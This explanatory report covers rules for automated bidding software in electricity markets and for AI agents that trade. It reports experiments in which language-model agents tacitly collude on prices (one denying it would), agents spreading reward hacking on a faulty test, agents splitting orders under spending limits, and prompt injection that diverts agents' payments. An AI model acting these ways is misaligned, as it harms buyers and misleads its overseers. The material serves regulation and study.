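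Ownership has spread much less among the gas, hydro and diesel plants that run for long periods when wind, solar and batteries fall short. The three largest owners held 56% of that capacity in both mid-2024 and late 2025, and in New South Wales their share rose from 93% to 96%. In Queensland, the market still needed at least one of its two largest suppliers throughout the evening peak.

Kelly also gives five reasons to doubt that bidding software will collude. Battery owners set their own limits on the software. They also have different goals, since some sell power to households and others have long-term contracts. An owner who stops colluding while others continue can make more money. Software suppliers would be breaking the law for a small gain to their customers. And the market may be too complicated for the programs to coordinate.

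The last two points are stronger objections to the idea that programs learn to cooperate than to the idea that shared software keeps prices high. When one supplier places the bids for several companies, the programs don't have to learn a complicated pattern of retaliation. Kelly's first point depends on how often owners override the software. Eschenbaum thinks they rarely do, because the calculation is complex, but neither he nor Kelly has counted how often it happens. Differences between owners should make their bids harder to align, and may help explain why shared profits account for only part of the pattern in Eschenbaum's data.

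New battery owners can also use market power on their own. RenewEconomy's *Charge, Discharge, Dominate* analysed the AER's reports on five-minute intervals with prices above A$5,000 in 2023 and 2024, which list the rebids that contributed to each spike. In the second half of 2024, batteries were involved in nearly as many of these intervals as any other type of plant, although they made up less than 3% of capacity. The article also describes how a company with other plants could discharge its battery early so that supply is short an hour later, then earn the higher price on its gas or wind output. A battery can be involved in a spike without causing it, and the figures predate 2025, when battery capacity grew from 2.2 GW to 6.1 GW.

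The AER and Eschenbaum can both be right because they asked different questions. The AER looked at how the market changed as batteries arrived, while Eschenbaum asked how the same batteries would have bid if each had served only its owner. If batteries have lowered the average price by even 10 cents per MWh, buyers have saved more than three times what the shared software is estimated to cost them. The AER has not separated the effect of batteries from that of wind and solar, but batteries have very likely lowered the price by more than 10 cents.

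The harm from shared software could grow, since companies have committed to building another 6.5 GW of batteries, and batteries will set the price in more intervals as these are added. Attracting more owners won't necessarily help, because new owners without a trading team depend most on outside software. A few software suppliers may therefore end up placing more of the bids.

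## 2024 to 2026: electricity regulators write rules for bidding software

Most power market rules are written for traders who decide each bid and can explain it afterwards. Since 2024, regulators have begun to write rules for the software that now places many bids. The European Union's rules are binding. The Australian Energy Regulator (AER), which enforces the market rules in eastern Australia, has so far published only advice, and Britain has just received the report of an independent review.

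| | Eastern Australia, binding rules | Eastern Australia, AER advice of August 2026 | European Union, binding since May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | The company that sells the power | The same company, and perhaps its software supplier | The company that trades |
| What to record | A reason for each rebid, with notes made at the time for late ones | The program's triggers, thresholds and standing instructions, or logs of its inputs, logic and outputs | How the company develops and uses its algorithms, kept for five years |
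| Human control | Staff available at all times to respond to AEMO | An owner able to check or change bids before they reach AEMO | Trading limits and safeguards against mistaken orders |
| Notice to regulators | None specific to software | None | The company must notify its national regulator and ACER, the EU agency |

### Europe copies its financial rules

The EU added duties for algorithmic traders to REMIT, its law against manipulation in wholesale energy markets, in a revision that took effect on 7 May 2024. Financial firms already had similar duties under MiFID, the EU's financial markets directive. According to *Use of algorithmic trading on the energy market has increased strongly*, a summary by the Dutch competition and energy regulator ACM, trading systems must have effective limits, cope with disruptions and not send mistaken orders. Regulators can demand information about the algorithms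 at any time and fine companies that break the rules.

ACM warns of a "robot battle". For example, two programs may each be set to keep the highest bid. If one raises its bid by 10 cents, the other raises its own, and the price climbs although neither company needs more power. Other traders may mistake the rise for a sign of a shortage.

AEMC staff describe a similar loop between two Amazon sellers of a textbook called *The Making of a Fly*. One program charged 1.27 times its competitors' average price and the other charged 0.9983 times the lowest, so each round raised both prices by about 27%. Starting from $50, the price would take 55 rounds to pass $23 million, about the level it reached in 2011. The staff call this algorithmic collusion, but neither seller could profit from a price that nobody would pay. The programs were out of control, and a simple price limit would have stopped them.

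For its study, ACM interviewed traders and trading platforms and surveyed a larger group. Most programs followed fixed rules with settings chosen by traders, though self-learning ones were slowly spreading. All participating companies reported having internal procedures and preset limits, but ACM did not test whether these worked. In July 2025 it announced checks on companies' risk controls, and that December it concluded that traders had reduced the risks but needed to do more.

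Limits work better against a runaway program than against one that keeps prices a few euros too high, because the second program may never reach a limit. The duty to notify could help with both. Australia has no list of companies that bid by algorithm, and the researcher who studied shared battery software had to infer each battery's supplier. Notices that named the suppliers would have made this unnecessary.

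### Three unattractive choices

In 2024 AEMC staff wrote a paper on algorithmic collusion, meaning tacit collusion by pricing software, and the commission released it in September 2025. The staff describe a "trilemma" for policymakers. If they wait for collusion to appear, customers pay higher prices in the meantime. Detecting it may be too expensive. Banning pricing software would lose its benefits, including cheaper entry for small companies.

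Detecting collusion takes a lot of work, partly because an auditor can't rely on checking what data a program uses. The staff cite Courthoud (2021), which shows that this check may not reveal whether the program can learn to collude. Another proposed test requires companies to retrain their programs from scratch, which takes too long for a routine check.

The staff worry most about a small shift that many sellers make together. In their illustration, each generator holds back a tenth of the power in its seven cheapest price bands. Suppose the owners of the example region's four cheapest plants each hold back 12%. They offer 880 MW of the 900 MW needed, the gas plant supplies the rest, and the price rises from A$60 to A$90. The wind farm sells 36 MW less but earns A$5,760 an hour more. If Company A then goes back to offering everything at cost, the price returns to A$60, and the wind farm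 earns A$2,160 an hour less than if it held nothing back. Its owner can stop after five minutes, so trying the strategy risks little money.

The staff add that the 2021 move to five-minute payments raised the number of times sellers interact from 48 to 288 a day. That overstates the change, because AEMO was already running the auction every five minutes.

### What rivals can see

The staff's clearest advice is for AEMO to publish less. They want it to release only the information sellers need to bid efficiently, and nothing that would let them predict a rival's prices or its ability to store or generate power. They cite a study of petrol stations in Perth, where each station could see every other station's price for the next day, and tacit collusion raised profit margins by up to 57% between 2010 and 2015.

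In the power market, AEMO publishes detailed data on network limits, which software companies use to estimate rivals' output for the rest of the day. The staff suggest publishing only the limits that are currently restricting the market, or delaying the release of past bids.

In July 2025, two months before the paper came out, AEMO took the opposite approach and began publishing how much energy batteries held. This had mixed effects on bidding.

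Publishing less would also make it harder for outsiders to check the market. The shared-software study was possible only because AEMO publishes every bid. Delaying that data by a few months seems better than withholding it, because researchers would still get the evidence and the data would be less useful to rivals. Neither delaying nor withholding it would affect a software company that bids for several owners, because the company already has its customers' data.

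### Advice in place of a rule

In December 2025 a review of the eastern market's design, chaired by Tim Nelson, recommended that the market authorities study the risks and opportunities of algorithmic bidding and change the rules if necessary. Energy ministers asked the AEMC to lead that work.

In a March 2026 consultation paper, the Australian Energy Regulator (AER) proposed covering automated bidding in its Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline, which sets out what sellers must record about a rebid. It planned to finish the revision in September. In June it postponed the work because the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) wanted to pause a separate reform, covering household batteries and flexible appliances, that the revised guideline also had to address. The guideline in force dates from 2019, with minor changes since.

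On 5 August the AER published its advice on software separately, in the bulletin *Automated bidding and utilisation of third-party services*. The bulletin has no legal force. *Electricity Market Participants on Notice* (2026), a summary by the law firm K&L Gates, confirms that the bulletin creates no new obligations, though the existing rules on bids still apply to software.

The AER considers it riskier for software to send bids straight to AEMO if the owner can't verify or adjust them. It advises owners to vet a supplier before signing a contract, adapt the software to their own plant, monitor it and plan for faults. A battery that rebids every five minutes submits 288 rebids a day, too many for a person to review individually. In practice, the owner needs a second program to enforce limits and a person who can take over.

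The AER says that a bidding program's logs can serve as the record made at the time of a bid change, provided they capture the inputs, decision logic and outputs. Suppose a battery's program changes its bids whenever its price forecast moves by more than A$50. At 5.40 pm it raises its forecast of the 7 pm price from A$180 to A$260, so it moves 30 MW from a price of A$170 to A$250. A log of the two forecasts, the A$50 threshold and the new bid would let an investigator check each step.

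"Decision logic" is harder to record if a self-learning program chooses the bid, because its logic may consist of millions of numbers. The owner could save a copy of each version of the program, so that an investigator could rerun it with one input changed. The log should also record the program's objective, because the same bid might maximise the battery's own profit, the profit of all the owner's plants or the profit of the supplier's other customers. A log of only forecasts and thresholds might not show which.

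That distinction matters for the AER's advice on competition. The regulator expects a supplier to bid independently for each customer, based on that customer's plant, portfolio and commercial aims, and warns that cartels and concerted practices are illegal. But it is unclear whether Australian law covers collusion that software learns by itself. AEMC staff cite a 2021 article in which the legal scholar J. Chan argues that the law doesn't. Chan proposes making companies report changes to their algorithms, and extending the ban on concerted practices to companies that knew of such conduct and took no reasonable steps to prevent it. The staff doubt that anyone can define which changes are worth reporting.

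### Who should answer for the software

*Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline* (2026), a submission from the Australian Financial Markets Association (AFMA), objects to the AER's claim that software suppliers may share liability. The law covers anyone "directly or indirectly concerned in" a breach. AFMA argues that authorities typically use such provisions against "getaway drivers, not car manufacturers", and that the threat of liability may discourage suppliers from selling in Australia. It prefers the approach in financial markets, where a firm that lets clients trade through its systems remains responsible for every trade and must maintain adequate controls.

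The comparison with car makers suits a supplier that sells a program and leaves the settings to the owner, but it is weaker when the supplier runs the bidding as a service for several owners. If a faulty update makes ten batteries bid wrongly, all ten owners have broken the rules because of the supplier's mistake. Owners could recover some of the cost through their contracts, but a small owner may have little power to negotiate such terms. The AER kept the warning in its August bulletin.

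AFMA also called the AER's plans premature while the AEMC was still working on the subject. But some of its own members thought that frequent late rebids by batteries could move market results away from efficient prices. Others complained that the reasons attached to automated bids had too little detail to show the bids' purpose, and that nobody had much experience of how the software behaves under stress.

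Fluence (2026), which makes the Mosaic bidding software, argued in a submission to the federal energy department that existing law is enough because of how the software works. Mosaic uses machine learning to forecast prices, then searches for the best bids within limits set by the market's rules, the battery's physical condition and the owner's strategy. Fluence contrasted this with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from trial and error and may not respect such limits. It added that most battery rebids include a required update on how much power the battery can make available later in the day.

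This addresses the fear that programs will learn to collude well, but a program can stay within every limit and still withhold power if its objective rewards that. The need to update a battery's availability every five minutes also doesn't fully explain why the AER saw some batteries rebid several times within one interval.

Fluence says at least one human trader is always on shift, although AEMC staff had heard of desks left unstaffed overnight. As evidence of human control, Fluence cites volatile days in June 2025, when many batteries rebid less often than usual and used a narrower range of prices. It also says that bids dictated by a person can be "indistinguishable" from automated ones. That is a good reason to label which bids are automated, as AEMC staff suggested, because outsiders otherwise can't verify Fluence's account.

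Consumer advocates, by contrast, objected that the rules were too weak. The Justice and Equity Centre, a Sydney legal and policy organisation, told the AER that transparency would not prevent implicit collusion and that the proposed duties were too vague to enforce. It called for new powers to judge a bid against all the plants a company owns, because a bid that looks reasonable for one plant may be designed to raise the income of another. It warned that weak rules could create an impression of regulation "where none meaningfully exists".

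### A software error in Western Australia

Western Australia has its own power market and regulator, the Economic Regulation Authority (ERA). Unlike in the eastern market, sellers may not bid more than their reasonable cost of production. State-owned Synergy is the state's largest generator and retailer. Synergy says its first big battery, at Kwinana, began commercial operation in October 2023. It can deliver 100 MW for two hours.

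Late that year, an error in Synergy's trading software began producing bids that were too high. Heynes (2026), in *Synergy fined over Kwinana battery software error in Australia*, reports the ERA's estimate that this added about A$9.5 million to wholesale costs over eight months, while Synergy gained about A$850,000 in revenue. The added cost was about eleven times Synergy's gain because a bid that sets the market price raises what buyers pay every generator.

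RenewEconomy's *Big battery owner slapped with hefty fine for pushing up power prices* reports that Synergy broke the rules in 83 five-minute intervals. That is less than seven hours in total, or about one interval in 850 over the eight months.

The ERA fined Synergy A$1.2 million in September 2026, about two years after the overpricing ended. Synergy had fixed the error when it learned of it, cooperated and admitted the breach, which the ERA accepted was accidental. Synergy must give the ERA full details of the fix and submit it to an independent audit if the ERA considers one necessary. Synergy agreed to pay A$30 million in an earlier case over above-cost bids in 2016 and 2017 that the ERA linked to market power.

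A smaller penalty for an accident is reasonable, but companies have much less reason to look for software errors that make them money than for errors that lose them money. Synergy's fine was 1.4 times its gain. A company that expected the same gain and fine, but thought its chance of being caught was below about 70%, would have no financial reason to look for such an error. Basing the fine partly on the A$9.5 million cost to buyers would give companies a stronger reason to test their software.

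### What would have caught the error sooner

Whatever the fault was, it produced bids above cost, and a second program could have checked for these before they reached the market. Suppose the battery charges at A$60 per MWh, loses 15% of the energy and incurs A$20 of wear for each MWh it sells. Its direct cost is about A$91 per MWh sold. If the highest price forecast for later in the day is A$200, a bid of up to A$200 might be reasonable, but a bid of A$600 should trigger an alarm. The checking program would need its own data, because it would miss the error if both programs used the same wrong cost figure.

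Synergy could also have tested the software before launch on invented days for which its staff knew the right bids. Testing then would have made sense because the overpricing began within about three months of the battery's commercial start.

An error that appears only in unusual conditions might pass both checks, so someone should also review results. Each morning, a program could list every interval in which the battery set the price and compare its bid with its estimated cost. The 83 breaches occurred once every three days on average. If the extra cost accrued evenly, finding the error within a month would have saved buyers about A$8.3 million. The regulator could run the same comparison using the operator's records.

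A detailed log would have helped Synergy find the faulty step once somebody suspected a problem, but someone has to check a log against a standard to detect a problem in the first place. In Western Australia, the cost rule is that standard. The same bids might not have broken any rule in the eastern market, where sellers may bid up to the cap.

Checking prices would also miss bids that misstate what a plant can do. InDaily's *SA's big battery operator fined over rules breach* (2022) reports that the operator of the Hornsdale battery in South Australia had to pay A$900,000 over offers made between July and November 2019. After a software glitch, the battery could not provide the emergency grid-stabilising services that AEMO was paying for. A log of those offers might have looked normal, so the operator would have had to test how the battery responded to a disturbance.

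### When charging sets the price

Batteries set the electricity price in Western Australia in 17.6% of intervals in January 2025 and 90.7% in July 2026, according to the analytics firm Modo Energy. In 58% of the intervals where batteries set the price, the deciding bid was an offer to charge, which is a harder problem for regulators than overpriced sales.

SolarQuotes' *Are Synergy's Batteries Gaming WA's Power Market?* (2026) describes Modo's analysis of 12 July 2026, when Synergy's batteries raised their charging from 229 MW to 640 MW between 1 am and 2 am and the price rose from about A$120 to more than A$350 per MWh. On 71 days when the batteries charged at high prices, Synergy paid A$7.3 million for the power, while its generators earned A$18.4 million during the same events. Company A had the same incentive in the example region, because charging a battery raised the income of its coal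 plants.

These figures don't establish a breach, and nobody has shown that Synergy charged its batteries to raise prices. The batteries may have needed the energy to meet obligations to the grid, and the generators would have earned much of their A$18.4 million anyway. However, Modo's analyst found that the batteries could have bought the same energy on 12 July at a lower peak price by charging more in cheaper intervals.

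In August, the ERA opened a review of its guidance on acceptable bids, which it announced in its *Offer Construction Guideline* (2026). In its discussion paper, the ERA takes the view that a charging bid should reflect the efficient operation of the individual battery and not the owner's other plants. When software makes the bids, an auditor could test this by rerunning the program with the other plants' income removed. If the charging bids fall, the program was counting that income.

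### Software that raises its own baseline

Britain's review covers the wider electricity system, not just large power plants. *AI deployment in electricity networks*, published in September 2026 by Lucy Yu, the AI Champion for Clean Energy, makes recommendations on risk-based operation, benefits for consumers and faster use of proven AI. It also recommends clear governance as systems become more autonomous. The recommendations don't bind companies.

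Home energy software shows why governance matters even when each user is small. Some schemes pay households to use less power than a baseline, usually estimated from their past use. Suppose a scheme pays £3 for each kilowatt-hour (kWh) a household uses below its average for 5 pm to 6 pm over the previous ten days. A household normally uses 1 kWh in that hour and another 3 kWh overnight to charge its car.

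Software that controls the car could instead charge it at 5 pm on those ten days. If evening power costs 20p per kWh more, this adds £6 to the household's bills and raises its baseline to 4 kWh. On the day of the scheme, the software goes back to charging overnight. The household uses its usual 1 kWh, collects £9 for using 3 kWh less than its baseline, and gains £3 overall. The grid gets no reduction from its normal load on the day it needs one, and has to supply an extra 30 kWh at busy times beforehand.

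A program told to minimise the household's total bill, including payments from the scheme, could find the trick without anyone designing it, and the household might never notice. JPMorgan's traders exploited a similar weakness in California by registering high costs, which set the size of their side payments.

A spending limit wouldn't help, and a log would record only a car charging at an odd time. Changing the baseline would work better. The scheme could compare each household with similar homes randomly left out of that day's event, so that no household could raise its own baseline. But if the same software ran all the homes, it could still raise the comparison group's use that day unless the organiser kept the selection secret.

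## 2025 and 2026: AI agents that buy, sell and negotiate

An AI agent can choose what to buy, look for sellers, negotiate and pay, often in a market with no common auction, whereas home energy software only chooses when to charge a car.

### Agents that already buy advertising

Rise, an agency in the Quad group, has used AI agents to buy ads for a supermarket client since June 2026, PPC Land reports. Rise checks that the agents stay within the parameters it set by reading a log kept by PubMatic, the platform that sells the ad space. The log records every change an agent makes and when.

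PubMatic published its controls on AI agents in August. The platform sets outer limits, and the advertiser adds its own rules and approves the ads and the ad space in advance. If an agent tries to exceed its authority, the system stops it until a person enters a one-time passcode, which leaves a record for any later dispute. PubMatic counted more than 80 agent-run campaigns and over 4,000 direct deals.

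*Approval threshold* (Rijo, 2026) gives the example of an agent with a $20,000 limit that must wait for approval to buy $25,000 of television advertising. If the limit covers only single purchases, the agent could place two orders of $12,500 without approval. It might do this without aiming to evade the rule, because small orders go through at once. A limit on the running total prevents this.

Something outside the agent also has to enforce the spending limit, because an agent can misread a prompt that tells it to stay on budget. A payment system can do this by blocking any spending over the limit. Elizabeth Harden of the agency WPP Media told an industry panel that people should be involved in every task. In *Telling an Ad Agent to Stay on Budget Is Not a Control*, Brinsa (2026) asks whether the software enforces that involvement.

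The published results are good, but the tests were small. Rouge Care, which sells red-light therapy products, let two agents plan and buy a $25,000 television campaign in spring 2026 and attributed more than $125,000 of sales to it. Like any advertiser's sales figures, that total may include purchases people would have made anyway. The buying agent also ran on the seller's side of the market, which creates the same conflict of interest as the ad platforms' own autobidders. In another test, the agency Butler/Till spent just under $10,000 on audio ads from the broadcaster iHeartMedia through agents that dealt directly with each other. *Faster Buying Won't Fix Programmatic Waste* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the price per thousand ads was 42% below the client's benchmark for direct purchases. Georgia-Pacific, a large advertiser, decided that same month that it was not ready to use buying agents.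 IBC's *Call my agent* (2026) describes most of the activity in October as experiments.

Agencies have so far reported trouble mostly with running costs. One employee at the agency Dept used 1.5 million tokens, the chunks of text that AI companies charge for, in a day. Another agency, PMG, now caps each person's daily tokens and reviews anyone who reaches the cap. In a demonstration in April, three agents used about €50 of tokens on one 25-minute task, which is 0.2% of a €25,000 campaign but 5% of a €1,000 one. KPMG found that 49% of the 2,145 senior leaders it surveyed had narrowed, delayed or paused their use of agents because costs exceeded the benefits. *Building an AI agent for ad management* (Newman, 2026) also describes problems with confident mistakes, too many alerts, and the delay between a click and a sale, which can make a working campaign look like a failure.

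Language models make poor bidders in fast auctions. *AIGB-R1* (2026) explains that large models are too slow for real-time ad bidding and that smaller ones plan much worse. *LBM* (Li and Cai, 2026), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, uses one model to reason about strategy and another to set the bids, because a language model working alone can invent facts and bid badly. *On the Role of Language Representations in Auto-Bidding* (2026) finds that a language model's summary of a campaign helps an autobidder but can't replace the numerical data. Agents therefore seem more likely to direct autobidders than to replace them.

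### Sellers' agents and price wars

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had two agents set prices against each other for 300 rounds. The agents sold similar products that each cost $1 to supply (amounts are scaled). Each agent saw both sellers' prices for the last 100 rounds, its own sales and profit, and notes it had written for itself. The agents could not exchange messages. The researchers prompted them to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation.

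If each seller did the best it could against the other in a single round, both would charge $1.47. A monopolist selling both products would charge $1.92. In a February 2026 run of the test with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, prices averaged $1.79 over the last 50 rounds, and profit was 22% above the competitive level. Simpler learning programs need far more practice to reach such prices.

Small changes in the prompt affected prices. In the original runs with GPT-4, one prompt ended with an instruction not to undermine profitability, and the other with a note that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Prices were above the competitive level with both prompts, but much higher with the first. Agents with either prompt already had the information that cutting the price sells more, so the note added nothing new.

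To find out why the agents kept prices up, the researchers reset finished runs to an earlier round and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence. Its price rose when the sentence was about avoiding a price war and fell when it was about undercutting the competitor. The agents' notes therefore had some effect on their prices, so they would be useful evidence for an investigator.

The prompt's wording also mattered in first-price auctions with two bidders. Agents each kept 11.5% of the item's value on average when the prompt stressed that lower bids bring higher profits, and 0.6% when it stressed that higher bids win more often.

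*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the pricing experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper model, and tested three remedies. The first was a warning in the prompt that the market was monitored. The second, modeled on the damages that cartels pay, cut a seller's profit in every round by an amount that grew with the seller's accumulated overcharge and the chance of detection. The third added a seller that set random prices around the competitive level. The table covers the prompt that stressed profitability.

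| Remedy | Average price | Distance from the competitive price to the monopoly price |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.73 | 57% |
| Warning in the prompt | $1.58 | 24% |
| Expected damages | $1.51 | 8% |
| Third seller | $1.33 | Below the competitive price |

The agents facing damages saw only their reduced profit, not the rule, yet their prices fell. Garra ran each version only seven times, with one model. Setting the damages also required knowing the competitive price. Garra could calculate it from the experiment's known demand formula, but a regulator would have to estimate it. In this market, an estimate 9% too high would let sellers charge $1.60 without penalty, which is 28% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

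### Buyers' agents and the first offer

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft simulated a market in which each of 100 customers and 300 restaurants had its own agent. Each customer wanted one to three dishes and one or two amenities, such as outdoor seating, and a meal missing even one of these was worth nothing to them. The customer's agent searched for restaurants, exchanged messages with them, received offers and paid.

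When the researchers gave the agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. When the agents searched for themselves, increasing the number of search results from three to 100 cut the customers' total gain by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few of the restaurants, however many they found.

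Every model also favoured the first offer it received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time, and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of replying first at 10 to 30 times, so a restaurant would gain more from answering faster than from cutting its prices. Power auctions avoid this problem by comparing all the bids for an interval together. A marketplace for agents could hold offers for a minute and then show them all at once. Bansal and colleagues did not test this, but the stronger models had little preference for the restaurant listed first in search results, which suggests that it would help.

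Some restaurants cheated by claiming false awards, inventing reviews or hiding instructions to the customer's agent in their descriptions (prompt injection). Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tactics. Hidden instructions often diverted every payment to the cheating restaurant when the customer's agent ran on GPT-4o or one of two small open models. Developers have since released stronger models, but a marketplace can't assume every customer uses one.

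### Language models in an electricity market

*Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub, 2026) simulates ten households selling solar power to ten others, with GPT-5-mini choosing the bids. A household could always sell to the utility at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour or buy from it at 20. Any price in between helped both sides, and theory predicts a price of 15 cents.

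Over 100 rounds the price climbed from about 14 cents per kWh to 18 and was still rising at the end. The utility charged 20 cents, so a buyer's saving fell from about 6 cents to 2. Sellers kept asking for slightly more because buyers had accepted the last increase, and buyers kept accepting because the utility was still more expensive. A simpler learning program settled at about 16.5 cents, but it needed around 40 rounds of failed trades to learn the market.

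A 20-cent cap would have changed nothing because the utility's price already set that limit. One model chose every bid, and supply always matched demand, so the result may not hold in a mixed market. Such tests could still help operators try out a rule before applying it to real bidders. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) reports that language models rank auction formats in the same order as people do.

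### Cheating that spreads

An agent that behaves well alone may behave worse among others. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems. Each problem had one faulty test that correct code failed, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code or report the fault.

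When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, after one agent's cheat appeared in the shared record as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Adding one sentence to the instructions to tell single agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted raised the number that cheated from 4 of 68 to 30 of 68.

An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents who saw the rejected cheats cheated anyway. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. When nobody had yet accepted the cheat, one warning cut the number of cheaters from 61 in 80 to 12, and a second cut it to 2. After the cheat had been accepted, 82% cheated despite a warning.

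Models differed widely, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and all the tasks were programming, so nobody knows whether a profitable trick would spread the same way among trading agents. If it does, a market that publishes its trades would show every agent which tricks had made money. The operator would do better to review unusual trades before publishing them than to reverse them later. In Vaid's test, copying fell only from 96% to 68% with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

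### Rules proposed for an economy of agents

Researchers who expect agents to trade on a large scale have borrowed many ideas from financial markets. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, worry that a crash like the stock market's in May 2010 could spread from agents' markets to the rest of the economy. They also expect people with better agents to get better deals, and to get them often because agents can negotiate so fast.

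One proposal would give each agent a lasting digital identity and signed credentials that record, for example, its completed sales. A regulator could revoke the credentials of an agent that broke the rules. Software would watch trades and freeze suspicious ones, a second automated layer would gather evidence, and people would judge the hardest cases from records that nobody can alter. For liability, the proposal would treat a group of cooperating agents as a single entity, as the law treats a corporation. Supervised pilots, such as managing a university campus's energy use, would come first.

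Later papers fill in parts of this plan. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) describes a circuit breaker that would trip when agents suddenly trade much more often or when one group captures too many resources. It would first raise fees or impose rate limits for the agents involved, and could eventually pause all non-essential activity. Trading would resume once the problem was identified and, if necessary, contained. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) calls for "Know Your Agent" checks, modelled on banks' checks on customers, and for a way to divide liability among users, deployers, model providers and digital wallet operators.

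*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) proposes registering each agent with a hash of its model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model. A changed agent would need a new audit. Agents could trade only under contracts precise enough for a formal check, which would exclude open-ended creative work and exploratory research.

### What the agents' markets lack

Power market rules rely on features that a general market of agents mostly lacks. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) points out that agents in an open market may not share an identity provider, a standard for judging work or a payment system.

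| Feature | Power auction | General market of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Standard good | A megawatt-hour at a given place and time | Goods and services of varying quality |
| One operator | Clears the auction and can order plants to run | Many platforms, and deals made outside them |
| Required bid format | Prices and quantities | Often free text with negotiable terms |
| Cost benchmark | Fuel prices and plant efficiency | Rarely available, sometimes not even to the seller |
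| Full records | The operator holds every bid | Scattered logs in different formats |

A price cap needs a standard good. If a rule limits the price of a translation to $100, a seller can deliver a worse one for $100, or charge $80 for the translation and $50 for formatting. The rule would need to cover the total price and include a way to check the work. A spending limit is much easier to apply to agents' purchases, because money is standard even when goods aren't. Google's payment protocol for agents already uses signed "mandates", which could carry such a limit. But a $500 limit would not stop an agent from paying $480 for a $300 flight.

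**Mitigation** requires a cost benchmark and an operator that can replace a price. Even with perfect cost data, the American formulas would set the wrong limits in the pricing experiment above. PJM's limit of cost plus 10% would be $1.10, well below the competitive price of $1.47, which includes a markup because the two products differ. New England's ordinary conduct test would allow prices up to 300% above a reference level of $1.47, or $5.88, which is three times the monopoly price. Each type of market would need its own margin. Costs are also uncertain. An executive at Rise described working out what its agents cost as "a very rough math equation". In a private negotiation, nobody can substitute a lower price.

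A **halt** on trading by AI agents needs a way to measure trouble, the power to stop every agent, and a plan for unfinished transactions. In *SolarChain-Eval* (2026), a simulated energy market, software sends a trade for review when physical limits are broken or supply falls short. A general market has no such physical measure, and a trigger based on the number of trades could stop trading on a busy shopping day. If only one platform halts trading, agents can move to another, so payment networks may be better placed to stop them. A halt could also leave a customer with a flight but no hotel, so the rule would need cancellation rights or exemptions for essential purchases. It would also need to avoid announcing a deadline, because agents could rush to trade before it, as share traders did in China in 2016.

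A log needs to identify each agent's owner across platforms. Otherwise one company could run fifty agents that look like fifty competitors. A hash of the model isn't enough, because in the experiments a different sentence in the prompt changed prices even when the model stayed the same. The log would also have to include the prompt and the agent's notes, and checking them would require a standard. Bidding software in power markets raises the same issues, but the market operator already knows which company is responsible for each bid.

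Rules that look sensible individually can also interact. *Diagon* (2026) studied a test market in which agents hire one another and found that local rule changes could cause unintended shifts across the whole market. This supports trying rules in small pilots before applying them widely.

### The case for ordinary law

Some of these problems may not need new rules. A company that lets software buy for it can answer for the contracts the software makes, just as Australian power companies answer for their autobidders' bids. Consumer law already forbids false awards and invented reviews, and competition law forbids sellers to fix prices, whether people or programs carry out the agreement. These laws apply without a standard good, a single operator or a required bid format, so courts can use them for translations as well as flights. The market is also still small, and detailed rules written now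 could lock in the wrong design. Michael Barrett, who runs the ad exchange Magnite, expects agents using the new common protocols to spend at most about $700 million on ads in 2027.

Enforcers don't accept that a company can blame its software. In May 2026 Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official who oversees criminal antitrust cases, said that "'The model did it' is not compliance." Garra's experiment also suggests that damages could restrain sellers' agents without rules on how they set prices.

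That argument is weakest for sellers who never agreed to anything. The economist Timo Klein warned in 2020 that existing enforcement is poorly suited to self-learning software, because the companies using it may not know what strategy it has learned. When a merchant asked GPT-4 whether it would collude, it answered with a firm no, although it had kept prices high in the experiments. Garra's damages also arrived in every round, whereas FERC took almost three years to penalise JPMorgan. Few people will sue over a $3 overpayment, even if a thousand people each overpay by that much.

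Enforcing ordinary law also requires evidence. A customer whose agent paid a restaurant that cheated has a claim only if someone can show who ran the restaurant's agent and what messages it sent. Identity checks and logs would provide that evidence without setting anyone's prices. Treating a group of agents as a corporation would help only if the group had money to pay damages, so its owners would have to put up funds or buy insurance. Even complete records would not settle the case of two sellers whose agents separately learned to avoid a price war, because the records might show that neither seller broke the law.
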